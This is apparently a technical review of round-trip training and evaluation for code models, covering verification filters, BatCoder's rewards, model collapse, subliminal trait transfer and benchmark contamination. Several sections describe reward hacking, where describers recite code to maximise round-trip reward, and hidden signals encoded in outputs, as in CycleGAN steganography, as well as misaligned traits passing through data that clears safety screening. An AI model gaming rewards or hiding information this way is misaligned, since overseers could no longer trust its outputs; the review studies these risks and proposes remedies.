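| Docstring | Annotations | GPT-4 writes new annotations, and Dafny proves the two sets equivalent |
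| Annotations | Docstring | GPT-4 writes three docstrings and judges whether any matches |
| Code | Docstring | GPT-4 writes three docstrings and judges whether any matches |

Each check can catch errors that the others miss. Suppose a function should return the largest number in an array, and its annotation only requires the result to be at least as large as every element. Dafny would accept a program that returns the maximum plus one. But the annotations generated from the docstring would also require the result to occur in the array, so Dafny could not prove the two sets of annotations equivalent.

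On a set of textbook-level programs that Sun and colleagues wrote by hand, Clover accepted 87% of the correct examples and rejected all of the deliberately incorrect ones. On MBPP-DFY-50, a collection of Dafny programs by other researchers, it accepted 89% of the correct programs and found six incorrect ones that the collection's creators had missed. On the hand-written set, b = 0 in the formula above, so every accepted pair is good, whatever the starting share. This result shows how strict a filter can be when it relies on proofs and test outputs as well as a model's judgment, though b is unlikely to be exactly zero for harder programs, and very little existing code has formal annotations.

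### Training on the score

In reinforcement learning, a model produces several outputs, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce outputs like those with high rewards. Xia and colleagues' translation method already rewarded a system for recovering the original sentence. *BatCoder* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to code, training one model in both directions without human-written descriptions.

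For each function c, the model writes eight descriptions. The method filters and rewrites them to fit a required format, and the model writes one program c′ from each description d that survives. The rewards are

reward for the program = S(c, c′)

reward for the description = S(c, c′) · V(d)

S is a similarity score between 0 and 1 from CSSG, a tool that compares how the statements in two programs depend on one another. V(d) is 1 for a description in the required format, 0.5 for one with redundant content, and 0 for one that can't be used to write code. Neither reward involves running the programs.

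Xu and colleagues trained two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models this way. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved before and after.

| Benchmark | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 68.3 → 71.3 | 73.2 → 76.8 |
| MBPP+ | 62.2 → 66.4 | 68.0 → 69.3 |
| Ruby problems | 0.0 → 10.6 | 3.1 → 13.0 |
| Go problems | 33.8 → 37.7 | 34.4 → 39.0 |

The gains in Python are small. On HumanEval+, the larger model solved six more problems. The gains in Ruby are large, but the model initially solved a third of the problems in Go and none in Ruby, so it probably had trouble with something basic, such as the form of the answer, which a little practice could fix.

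In a further experiment on Ruby with the smaller model, Xu and colleagues compared BatCoder with ordinary training on the model's own descriptions paired with the original code. The model scored 10.6% with BatCoder and 6.2% with ordinary training. When they rewarded only the program and not the description, it scored 1.9%.

They conclude that improving the descriptions is essential. The result fits that explanation, because a program writer learns little from descriptions that leave out what it needs. But the result would also fit if the descriptions contained more and more of the code, so that the program writer was trained to copy valid Ruby. The benchmarks score only code, so they can't distinguish between these explanations. It would help to measure how much the descriptions overlap with the code, or to give the descriptions to another model or to programmers.

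### Recitation

Allamanis and colleagues had warned that this problem could "arise naturally" if researchers trained a model to maximize round-trip correctness. A describing model can ignore its instructions and repeat the code, and a code-writing model can copy what it receives. The round trip is then perfect even though it involves no description or understanding of the code.

Training on this reward can push a model towards copying the code into its descriptions, even if the model has no intention to cheat. Suppose a model writes eight descriptions of a function. Six state its purpose and lead back to equivalent code 70% of the time, while two go through the code line by line and succeed 95% of the time. The average reward is (6 · 0.70 + 2 · 0.95) / 8 = 0.7625. The line-by-line descriptions score about 0.19 above the average and the others about 0.06 below it, so training makes line-by-line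 descriptions more common. An even closer paraphrase can then outscore those in the same way, and the process can continue until the description is a copy of the code, which no other description can outscore.

Models also start close to this behaviour. Dristi and Dwyer found that ordinary models often narrate code step by step. Suau and colleagues found that word problems were easier to turn back into the original expression when their wording was closer to it.

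A similarity score like BatCoder's adds to the pressure to copy the code into the description. Two correct programs for task 472, one using sets and one using sorting, have different structures, so S can be low even though they behave identically. A description therefore gets a higher reward if it reveals which method the original program used, although a user may not care. BatCoder also allows up to 1,500 tokens per response, enough to repeat most functions in full. The training omits the usual penalty for moving too far from the original model because Xu and colleagues found that it restricted learning too much, but the penalty would also have slowed any drift towards copying. The format factor V may discourage copied code, but a description that recites the code in ordinary prose could still fit the format.

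*Round-trip Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a method for chemistry models that rewards an output y by the log-probability that the model assigns to the original input x when given y. This takes less compute than generating x again. Here too, returning the input unchanged would earn a high reward, so the method adds a format reward large enough that an output in the wrong format can never outscore one in the right format. The paper reports that this easily prevents copying. A similar rule for code could reject descriptions that contain Python syntax, but it couldn't distinguish a useful explanation from the same code spelled out in English.

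### Hidden signals in image translation

Models can also satisfy a round-trip objective without visibly copying anything. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, found a case in CycleGAN, a method that trains two neural networks to translate between two kinds of image. They used about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 street maps. One network, F, turns photographs into maps, and the other, G, turns maps into photographs. Training rewards them for producing realistic images and penalizes the difference between an original and its reconstruction:

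loss = ‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖

A map doesn't show the colour of a roof or the position of every tree, so many photographs correspond to one map. Yet the reconstructions were nearly identical to the original photographs. In one example, a pattern of black dots on a white roof reappeared in the reconstruction, even though the map showed that area as solid grey.

Chu and colleagues increased the contrast of the maps and found fine variations in areas that had looked blank. Changing the maps by about 1% of the brightness range, too little for a person to notice, ruined the reconstructions. So did saving a map as a JPEG file, which discards fine detail. They also edited a tree into a photograph and recorded how the generated map changed. When they added the changes for trees in two different places to the original map, the reconstructed photograph contained both trees. Network F had evidently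 learned to store details of the photograph in the map, and G had learned to read them.

The objective has the same structure as a round trip through a description. A good description also leaves out details, so many programs fit it, but the reward is highest when the round trip reproduces the original program. Word choice can carry a hidden signal, since a description with 20 places where either of two words would do can distinguish about a million programs without changing its meaning.

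CycleGAN shows that training for reconstruction can produce hidden signals, but it doesn't show that language models will develop them when describing code. Its training directly adjusts every pixel of a map to improve the reconstruction, whereas a language model would have to find useful wordings by sampling whole descriptions. Reciting the code is much easier for a language model to discover and gets just as much reward, so it is probably the more immediate risk.

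### Remedies

Length limits make long passages harder to copy. Allamanis and colleagues capped descriptions at 128 characters so that models would have to summarize concisely and wordy models would gain no advantage. But their code regions could be as short as 32 characters, so a description could still contain the shorter ones in full. A tighter limit would also remove legitimate details.

A separate reader whose parameters stay frozen during training can't learn a private encoding together with the describer. This prevents the kind of joint adaptation suggested by Chu and colleagues' finding that G became easier to steer as training went on, as if the two networks were cooperating. But a describer can still learn to exploit a frozen reader's weaknesses. By adjusting only the input to a trained G, Chu and colleagues could make it produce almost any chosen photograph from almost any map,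 with changes too small to see. Scoring descriptions with several readers, including some that play no part in training, would make such weaknesses harder to exploit. Changing the reader doesn't prevent recitation, though, because any competent reader can copy code from a description.

Another approach is to alter the message between the two steps. *Focus on Content not Noise* (2023) removes the finest detail from CycleGAN's images of cell nuclei, which destroys the hidden signal but also erases some real features, such as small spots inside the nuclei. Similarly, another model could paraphrase a description before the reader receives it. This would remove most signals hidden in the choice of words, but a careless paraphrase could also drop a condition that the code needs.

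People can easily recognize a description that only recites the code. When Chen and colleagues graded docstrings by hand, they did not accept copied code as a correct description. But grading 1,640 docstrings was slow, and reinforcement learning may need far more ratings, so people could realistically check only a sample. They would also miss a hidden signal, as anyone looking at the CycleGAN maps would have. SONAR's abstraction score could automate part of the check, but vague descriptions also score well, so it would need to be combined with a measure of correctness.

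Execution tests address a different weakness by rewarding a program for its behaviour instead of its structure. The description can then leave the method open, which removes one reason to reveal the code. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends basing rewards for code generation on execution whenever reliable tests exist. Where none exist, a model can write its own, but *ZeroCoder* (2026) warns that such tests often let wrong programs pass. It therefore trains the model to write better tests and better code at the same time. Even perfect tests can't prevent recitation, because copied code passes them.

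Test results also provide little guidance early in training, when most programs fail, so researchers often add rewards that are easier to earn. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) found that the total reward rose with the number of added rewards, while the reward for passing tests stayed low and erratic. A rising total reward is therefore weak evidence that a model writes better code.

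One way around this is to make the extra reward conditional. The survey describes Posterior-GRPO, a 2025 method that rewards good reasoning only when the resulting code passes its tests. A round-trip method could likewise reward a description's readability and abstraction only if the rebuilt program works. A vague description would then usually earn nothing, and one that recites the code would earn less than a clear explanation that leads to equally good code.

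## When model-written code and descriptions return to training

Filters and rewards decide which programs and descriptions a model learns from in one round of training. Its output can then reach later models, either because researchers reuse it as training data or because programmers publish it and somebody collects it from the web. Repeating this cycle carries three risks:

- Variety can shrink as rare kinds of program or description disappear from the data. The evidence is mostly mathematical, with support from experiments on prose and images.
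- Errors can build up as each model learns the mistakes of earlier ones and adds its own. Experiments on code support this, but they used small models.
- Traits can spread when a model acquires a preference of the model that wrote its data, even though the data never mentions that preference. Researchers have shown this with number sequences, code and paraphrased text.

Shrinking variety and accumulating errors together make up what researchers call model collapse.

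### How rare programs disappear

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, show that variety can shrink even if every model learns its training data perfectly. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 programs. Of these, 900 are of one common kind, and the other 100 are each of a different rare kind. A model learns these proportions exactly and writes 1,000 new programs, which become the only training data for the next model. The chance that none of them is of a particular rare kind is

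(1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

About 37 of the 100 rare kinds therefore vanish in the first round. Later models have no examples of them to learn from and can't bring them back. The table shows the averages if the process continues.

| Round | Rare kinds left | Programs of rare kinds | Programs per surviving rare kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 63 | 100 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 47 | 100 | 2.1 |
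| 5 | 27 | 100 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 16 | 100 | 6.3 |

Rare programs still make up a tenth of the data on average, so counting them wouldn't reveal that rare kinds are disappearing. Eventually only one kind remains, and each kind's chance of being the survivor equals its starting share. Reaching that point takes hundreds of rounds in this example, but most of the rare kinds disappear within a few. Larger samples slow the loss. If the model wrote 10,000 programs in each round, nearly all the rare kinds would survive the first round.

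Real models also learn imperfectly, which adds errors to the sampling loss. Shumailov and colleagues trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text, and then trained a series of models, each on text generated by the one before. The model trained on real text had a perplexity of 34, which means that it was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. Over nine generations without any of the original text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. By the ninth, a prompt about the design of parish churches produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

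More of the generated text became highly probable under the first model, which suggests a loss of variety, and some became text that the first model would almost never have produced, which suggests accumulated errors. The generation method probably exaggerated the loss of variety, because it searched for highly probable continuations instead of sampling freely. Penalizing repetition didn't help, and perplexity roughly doubled compared with the original experiment. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original text in every round, performance fell only slightly.

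### Keeping the original data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues object in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that most earlier experiments discard the old data in each round, whereas in practice data tends to accumulate. If the 1,000 original programs in the example stay in the dataset and each model adds 1,000 more, no rare kind can disappear, but its share can shrink. After ten rounds, a kind that no model has reproduced would fall from one program in 1,000 to one in 11,000.

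Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained models with 9 to 125 million parameters on short children's stories. Error rose over the generations when new model-written stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old. The larger dataset explains only part of this difference, because error still rose, though more slowly, when the researchers replaced the old stories with a model-written set as large as the accumulated one.

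They also analysed a simple case in which each model fits a straight-line relationship to data from the model before it. If the first model has an error of 1, the error after n rounds is

- n, if new data replaces the old;
- 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, if new data replaces the old but the dataset grows by the same amount each round;
- at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n², if new data joins the old.

After ten rounds these come to 10, 2.9 and 1.5. The first two grow without limit, while the third never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. In round i, the new data is 1/i of the total, so its noise moves the fitted model 1/i as far and adds 1/i² to the squared error.

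This is a good answer to the claim that collapse is inevitable, but it doesn't show that model-written data is harmless, because error can stay below a limit while rare cases gradually disappear. In an experiment with photographs of faces, error still rose slowly when data accumulated, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that accumulating too much synthetic data can produce a worse model than training on the real data alone.

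The "real" stories in the language experiment came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The experiment therefore shows that, for text, keeping a fixed original dataset helps even when that dataset is itself model-written.

### Experiments with code

In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) trained each of four code models on its own programs for five rounds. In each round, the model generated programs, a filter selected 5,000 of them, and the model trained on those. Some filters were external, such as a check that the program compiles or a limit on repetition. Others used the model's own probabilities, either the probability it assigned to the program or how much more probability it gave to the label "good" than to "bad".

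The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on HumanEval+ and then on MBPP+. For each type of filter, it shows the version that ended with the highest HumanEval+ score.

| Model | At the start | No filter | External filter | Model's own filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder (1.1B) | 17.1 / 29.4 | 7.3 / 1.9 | 7.9 / 3.4 | 10.4 / 5.8 |
| StarCoder2-3B | 27.4 / 49.2 | 10.4 / 17.2 | 9.2 / 9.8 | 12.2 / 6.6 |
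| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 37.2 / 58.2 | 4.3 / 8.2 | 9.8 / 12.7 | 12.2 / 7.1 |
| Code Llama-7B | 28.7 / 38.8 | 13.4 / 21.4 | 17.1 / 9.0 | 13.4 / 17.5 |

Every model ended far below its starting score. Song and colleagues conclude that stable training requires external verification, but their results don't show that external filters are enough or even that they work better. Three of the four models scored higher on HumanEval+ with their own filters than with external ones. On MBPP+, StarCoder2 and Code Llama did best with no filter.

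None of the external filters checked whether a program gave the right answer. In the fifth round, 33.4% of Qwen's programs ran when no filter was used. The compile check raised that share to 89.8% of the selected programs, though a program that runs can still be wrong. When Qwen's own filter kept only the highest-scoring quarter of its programs, 32.0% of those ran. Song and colleagues also found that a model's ratings of its own programs could rise while its benchmark scores fell. They prove that filtering by a model's ratings is equivalent to not filtering if the model gives everything it writes the same rating.

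The comparison has no group trained for equally long on human-written code, so some of the decline may come from the training procedure rather than from reusing the models' output. Training a model on its own programs doesn't always harm it. CodeQwen1.5-7B improved after a single round of training on SelfCodeAlign data that it wrote itself. But the tasks for that data were drawn from real functions, and only answers that passed tests were kept. These two studies don't show which difference between them matters most.

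Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Shadows*, retrained Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B for ten generations, starting from 50,000 Python samples. Later generations' output was increasingly hard for the first model to predict, and its perplexity scores became more spread out. This shows that the code drifted from the original, but not that it became less varied or less correct, since Evertz and colleagues didn't run it. Like the children's stories, the original data was model-written. As the dataset's name indicates, it came from StarCoder2 and had already passed an execution filter.

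Evidence that errors build up in code is therefore stronger than evidence that variety shrinks. Song and colleagues argue mathematically that variety shrinks, but they treat retraining as a fixed linear operation, and their benchmark scores measure only correctness.

### What execution tests can't restore

Tests that check a program's answers are a stronger filter than the ones in Song and colleagues' experiment. But every filter works by changing the proportions of what the model has already produced. If p(c | x) is the probability that the model writes program c for task x, and r(x, c) is the chance that the filter accepts it, the selected programs follow

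q(c | x) = p(c | x) · r(x, c) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the overall acceptance rate for the task. When p(c | x) is zero, q(c | x) is zero too, however good the program would have been.

Suppose a model uses loops for a task 95% of the time, sets 5% of the time, and never sorting. If half of the loop programs and all of the set programs pass the tests, set programs make up 5 / (47.5 + 5), or about 9.5%, of the programs that remain. Filtering has made the data more varied, but sorting is still missing. If set programs failed more often than loop programs, filtering would make the data less varied. Only new data, such as programs from another source, can restore an approach that the model no longer uses.

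Tests can't show that a description is correct either, because they run only the program. A round trip does check the description, though not reliably.

### How much public code models write

Model-written code also gets into training data when developers collect public code without knowing who wrote it. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories for signs of coding agents: bot accounts, standard phrases in commit messages, tags in author names, and configuration files. They found over 320,000 agent commits a month, up from about 75,000 in December 2024. (The abstract gives the higher figure for April 2026, while a caption dates it to mid-2025.)

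These counts are minimums, since a programmer who pastes in code from a chatbot may leave no trace. In data up to autumn 2025, Khosravani and Mockus found 850,157 commits by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They found only 28,154 of these, or 3.3%, when they searched for its bot account alone. GitHub Copilot had left configuration files in 92,276 projects by December 2024, yet fewer than 0.5% of commits showed any sign of it.

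Commit counts also don't directly show what share of public code is model-written. Some commits change one line and others add thousands, and a programmer may have rewritten much of what an agent produced. Estimating the share requires a way to recognize model-written code that isn't labelled. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) trains a classifier for this on Python functions that people wrote and functions that several language models generated.

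A classifier's errors matter most when model-written code is rare. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of model-written functions and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If 2% of functions are model-written, it flags 0.02 · 0.9 + 0.98 · 0.05, or 6.7% of all functions, more than three times the true share. If 30% are model-written, it flags 30.5%. Researchers can correct for known error rates, but those rates may change when new models write in a different style.

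*A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) relies instead on comments in which programmers mention using AI. It identified 42,792 functions and similar units, and 9,843 whole files, as probably model-written. But perhaps few programmers write such comments, and those who do may use AI differently from the rest.

### Traits that pass through filtered data

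A preference can pass from one model to another through data that has nothing to do with it. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this effect in 2025, naming it subliminal learning, and published it in *Nature* in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through semantically unrelated data*. Their main experiment worked as follows:

1. Instruct a model, called the teacher, to love owls.
2. Have the teacher continue sequences of numbers.
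3. Discard any output that contains anything else.
4. Train a copy of the original model, called the student, on the remaining sequences without the instruction.
5. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student chose owls more often than before, although it had seen only numbers. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) repeated the code experiment with a teacher model that had a preference for cats. They removed every program containing the word "cat" and used GPT-5.4-nano to look for subtler references in the rest. A student trained on the remaining programs still acquired the preference. A few hints may have survived in names, comments or text strings, but the experiment with numbers shows that the effect doesn't depend on such hints.

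The size of the effect varies widely with the training settings and the prompt. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. Before training, 8.9% of Qwen's answers named a wolf. After training, 20.8% did with Cloud and colleagues' settings, and 50.4% did with better ones. The figure reached 97.9% when the training and test prompts both identified the model as ChatGPT.

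Paraphrases are closer to descriptions of code, because the teacher must keep the meaning of an existing text and can choose only the wording. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), GPT-4.1 nano was trained on a teacher's paraphrases of unrelated text. The table shows how often it then named the teacher's favourite animal, and how often a student trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases did.

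| Animal | Neutral teacher (%) | Teacher with the preference (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 34.0 | 53.1 |
| Eagle | 18.9 | 30.1 |
| Owl | 13.4 | 16.9 |
| Elephant | 8.8 | 11.4 |
| Wolf | 3.4 | 5.5 |

The increase for owls could be due to chance, and earlier attempts with dogs and flies produced no significant effect. A faithful paraphrase can therefore pass on a preference, but often passes on little or nothing.

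### Why the two models usually have to match

Cloud and colleagues found that subliminal learning works mainly when the teacher and student start from the same model. Blank and colleagues explain this through activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes while processing text. They measured how the instruction to love an animal shifts them:

v = average over prompts x of [ h(trait instruction + x) − h(neutral instruction + x) ]

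h stands for the activations, and v is the average shift, called a steering vector. Training on the teacher's output shifted the student's activations in a similar direction. When the researchers removed v from the teacher while it generated data, the student hardly picked up the preference. When they added v to a model without such an instruction, its data passed on the preference.

The vector slightly changes which numbers the teacher generates, in ways that depend on how that model works. A copy of the model can reproduce these changes by learning the same vector, which also makes it favour the animal. A different model represents the preference differently, so training on the same numbers doesn't give it that preference. In one test, adding the equivalent vector to another model, OLMo, made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers. This supports the explanation, although the test measured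 prediction and did not train one model on the other's data.

The explanation also accounts for some failures. For four of the 16 animals that Blank and colleagues tried with Qwen, including raccoons and frogs, adding the vector never made the model name the animal, and training on the teacher's data didn't pass on the preference either. The explanation is incomplete, though, because undoing the student's shift along its own vector removed more than half, but not all, of the learned behaviour.

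### Limits of the effect

Two teams, Nief and colleagues and Blank and colleagues, found subliminal learning only with LoRA, a method that leaves a model's original parameters fixed and trains a small addition to them. The effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the size of the addition, called its rank. For wolves, the share was 20.8% at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. When Nief and colleagues removed the system prompt after training, the share never exceeded 13.1%.

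They conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile result of particular training settings, but that may be too strong. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), the teacher generated data with a steering vector instead of an instruction, and the trait passed to students even when all their parameters were trained. A stronger signal in the data can apparently overcome the limit.

Harmful traits can also pass between models, though the transfer may be partial. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), students of a misaligned teacher, one trained to behave harmfully, became more misaligned, but less so than the teacher. Training misaligned students on data from an aligned teacher made them behave almost like the original model again. The paper suggests that extensive earlier safety training may explain why recovery was easier.

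Filtering for a trait is difficult because no individual number or line of code needs to refer to it. According to Nief and colleagues, earlier work traced the signal to the positions where teachers with different preferences would have chosen different tokens, and ignoring those positions in training removed the effect. But finding them requires comparing teachers whose preferences are known, so this method doesn't help against a trait nobody suspects. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) also found that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

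### When the code is real and only the description is generated

Pairing existing code with a generated description protects the variety of the programs, because no model resamples them. In the earlier example, all 100 rare programs would remain in the dataset. But the descriptions can still become uniform. If one model writes them all, the tuned model may train only on instructions in that model's style. A filter can also remove difficult or unusual programs whose descriptions fail a round trip.

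Models' tendency to favor common code affects these pairs differently, because the code stays unusual while its description may fit the usual version. If a date function deliberately treats 1900 as a leap year but its description doesn't mention this, training on the pair could teach a model to answer an ordinary request with unusual code.

Description errors build up only if a later describing model trains on them. Suppose a model trained on human descriptions omits an important condition 10% of the time. Each later model reproduces the omissions in its training data and also omits the condition in 10% of the remaining cases. If each model trains only on the previous model's descriptions, the omission rate reaches 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, by the fifth model and keeps rising. If half of the training descriptions in every round are complete ones written by humans, the rate levels off at about 18%.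 A pipeline that always uses the same describing model avoids this build-up but repeats that model's errors throughout the dataset.

Traits should also pass less easily when the description is only the input. In the subliminal learning experiments, students learned to produce what the teacher wrote. Here the student isn't trained to produce the description, so training should do little to teach it the describing model's habits. This is an inference from how the training works, and the experiments above didn't test it.

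The protection is lost when the student is trained to write the description, as in Llama 3's documentation dialogues or BatCoder's training in both directions. The student then learns the describing model's wording directly, as in the paraphrase experiment. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) measured such a change in wording in models that process images. One student trained on data from a teacher model with a preference for pandas. With animal names excluded, this student's wording was closer to the teacher's than a control student's was on 168 examples, further away on 71, and equally close on 95.

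Traits should transfer less when the describing model and the student have different base models, but several methods deliberately train a model on its own output. This is less of a concern if the describing model has no traits that the student lacks. The risk is greater if the describing model has had special instructions or extra training, which may have added traits that a closely related student could pick up.

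Transfer is still possible with human-written programs if a model chooses which ones to keep. Blank and colleagues describe a method for selecting part of an existing dataset so that training on that part creates a bias the original dataset didn't have. Their selection was deliberate, and an ordinary quality filter is much less likely to have this effect by accident.

All of these protections depend on people having written the "real" code. Code published before AI coding tools became common is the safest source, but it lacks newer libraries and languages. For more recent code, a project's history can help identify what people wrote. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* takes its human-written comparison code from before the first sign of AI in each repository, though developers could have used AI earlier without marking it.

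## When model-written data enters the tests

Model-written data can also distort the tests that researchers use to compare models. A training set may contain test problems or close variants, which is known as contamination. A model may also write a test or mark answers in a way that favours itself and related models. In both cases, a model's score can rise without the model getting better at programming.

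### How a test problem gets past a filter

HumanEval includes the function `sum_to_n`, which adds the numbers from 1 to n. Its reference solution is `return sum(range(n + 1))`. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found a similar problem in Code Alpaca, a model-written dataset of 20,000 instructions. The instruction asks for the sum of all numbers 1 to n, and the answer, `sum_all_nums`, adds them one by one in a loop. A model that learns this pair has learned to solve the HumanEval problem, but the longest run of words the two descriptions share is "1 to n".

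The usual filters look for much longer matches. OpenAI searched for shared runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4. A three-word limit would catch `sum_all_nums`, but also many harmless tasks. Descriptions that differ by one word can also need completely different programs. *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (Matton, Sherborne and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "return true if string is float" and "return true if string is verb".

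Round trips can easily produce such variants by accident. When Matton and colleagues searched GitHub for the HumanEval problems, they found every one at least 43 times, with a median of 99. If a pipeline collects one of these copies and a model describes it, the description is a paraphrase of a test problem. Inverse-Instruct keeps the original code as the output, so a search for benchmark solutions could still find the pair. If a model also rewrites the code, there may be no long match in either the description or the code.

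Yang and colleagues tested how much such variants can raise a score by having a language model rewrite the HumanEval problems with new names, styles and implementations. After training on the rewritten problems, CodeLlama-7B went from 32.9% to 67.7% on the originals, and CodeLlama-13B from 36.0% to 81.1%. For comparison, GPT-4 scored 67.0%. HumanEval tests Python, but training on solutions translated into C still raised the two models to 45.7% and 48.2%. The experiment is close to a worst case because the training data covered the whole benchmark.

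Yang and colleagues then tested several filters on 200 pairs of problems. Half the pairs contained a test problem and a variant of it, and the other half were random. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged pairs that are real matches with the share of real matches that the filter flags. A perfect filter scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

| Filter | Exact copy | Rewritten in Python | Translated into C |
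|---|---|---|---|
| Ten consecutive words in common | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Embeddings from CodeLlama | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| Embeddings from a text-search model | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Embedding search, then GPT-4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar content tend to have similar embeddings. The method in the last row uses embeddings to find the training examples closest to each test problem, then asks GPT-4 whether any of them is the same problem. Random pairs are easy to reject, so this experiment doesn't show how often GPT-4 would flag a problem that is merely similar.

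With this method, Yang and colleagues found variants of 21 of the 164 HumanEval problems (12.8%) in Code Alpaca and 13 (7.9%) in Evol-Instruct-Code, another model-written dataset. For Code Alpaca, they checked only the closest training example for each problem, so they may have missed some. A small sample of The Stack, a dataset of public code, also contained variants of 31 problems.

### Leakage or practice?

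To see how such data affects scores, Matton and colleagues added a 110,000-example version of Evol-Instruct to the training of Command R, a Cohere model. The model's HumanEval score rose by 9% and its MBPP score by 2%. But its score did not change on Less Basic Python Problems (LBPP), a set of 161 new problems whose authors were not allowed to copy from the web or a language model.

Leakage would produce this pattern, but LBPP is also harder than the other two benchmarks, and practice on easy problems may not help with hard ones. Matton and colleagues suggest that the two explanations may be hard to separate in principle. The number of short, self-contained programming exercises is limited, and a large synthetic dataset may cover most of them. A model could then score as well on HumanEval by memorizing as by learning to generalize.

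The filters used for the datasets described earlier would miss most variants. For Magicoder, Wei and colleagues removed every example that contained a benchmark's docstring or solution. They found only nine, and infer that their method is unlikely to add leakage beyond what the original code contained. But the low count is weak evidence, because the filter would have missed `sum_all_nums`. Their comparison of word similarity is more informative. Magicoder's examples were less similar to HumanEval on average than those in Code Alpaca or an Evol-Instruct dataset, though a low average doesn't rule out a few close matches.

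For OpenCodeInstruct, Ahmad and colleagues removed benchmark items from the original functions and later searched the generated instructions for word sequences that matched the benchmarks. Such a search misses paraphrased benchmark items, and a dataset of 5 million Python tasks has many chances to include one.

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) provides the most thorough measurement so far. They searched the training data of Olmo 3, which its developers publish, for duplicates, meaning tasks that would teach a model to solve a given test problem. They covered 1% of the pretraining data and all the later training data, using embeddings to find candidates and Gemini models to judge them. Every MBPP problem had at least one duplicate, as did 75.9% of the problems they tested from Codeforces, a programming-contest site.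 Seven published or standard filters together removed 10.87% of the Codeforces duplicates and 0.57% of the MBPP ones.

The figure for MBPP is less alarming than it sounds, because the definition behind it includes training tasks that are more general than the test problem. MBPP has problems like flattening a nested list. Any large collection of Python will contain such tasks, and a model could hardly learn Python without them.

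Spiesberger and colleagues also trained Olmo 3 on either exact copies or rewritten versions of half the MBPP problems, then tested it on both halves. Accuracy before training was 46.4%. Exact copies raised it to 63.0% on the half used for training but only to 48.8% on the other half. Rewritten versions raised it to 55.1% on the training half and 53.6% on the other, and also raised HumanEval accuracy from 55.3% to 67.0%. The standard errors are three to four points, so the smaller differences could be due to chance, but the HumanEval result suggests a real but narrow improvement in writing short Python functions in general.

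On MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles, the gains did look like inflation. The researchers mixed variants of half the puzzles into ordinary training data, at the rate they had estimated from the MBPP search (about four per puzzle in every 10,000 examples). All three models tested scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half than they did when trained without the variants. Olmo 3's score on a related benchmark stayed flat, but it had started near chance.

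Most companies don't publish their training data, so outsiders have to infer contamination from a model's behaviour. Keung and Yu (2026), in *Keep Evaluation Fair*, do this for code by examining features of the programs a model generates, including their correctness and their similarity to known code. Their method detected APPS problems known to be in StarCoder-7B's training data. Spiesberger and colleagues warn that tests for memorized text are unlikely to reveal training on variants of a test problem, since the model never saw the original wording.

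### When a model writes the test

New test problems avoid the leaks into training data that affect older ones, and models can write them cheaply. *AutoCodeBench*, by Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025), has 3,920 problems in 20 programming languages. DeepSeek-V3 turned real code snippets into complete solutions and wrote inputs for them. Running each solution on its inputs gave the expected outputs, and DeepSeek-V3 then wrote a problem description from the solution and its tests. Other models are tested on writing code from that description, so the procedure is a round trip in which DeepSeek-V3 always writes the description.

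Running the solution prevents a model from guessing outputs, but the tests then enforce whatever the solution does, even where the description leaves the behavior open. Suppose the solution were the lenient program from task 472, with a description that didn't mention repeats. The expected output for [1, 2, 2, 3] would be True. A related model that also tends to compare sets would pass, while a model that rejects repeats would fail, even though the description allows either reading. Chou and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 look for tests that demand more than the description does, but a related model may overlook the same gap. Any advantage this gave DeepSeek-R1 was not enough to put it first, as it scored 50.2% and Claude Opus 4 scored 52.4%.

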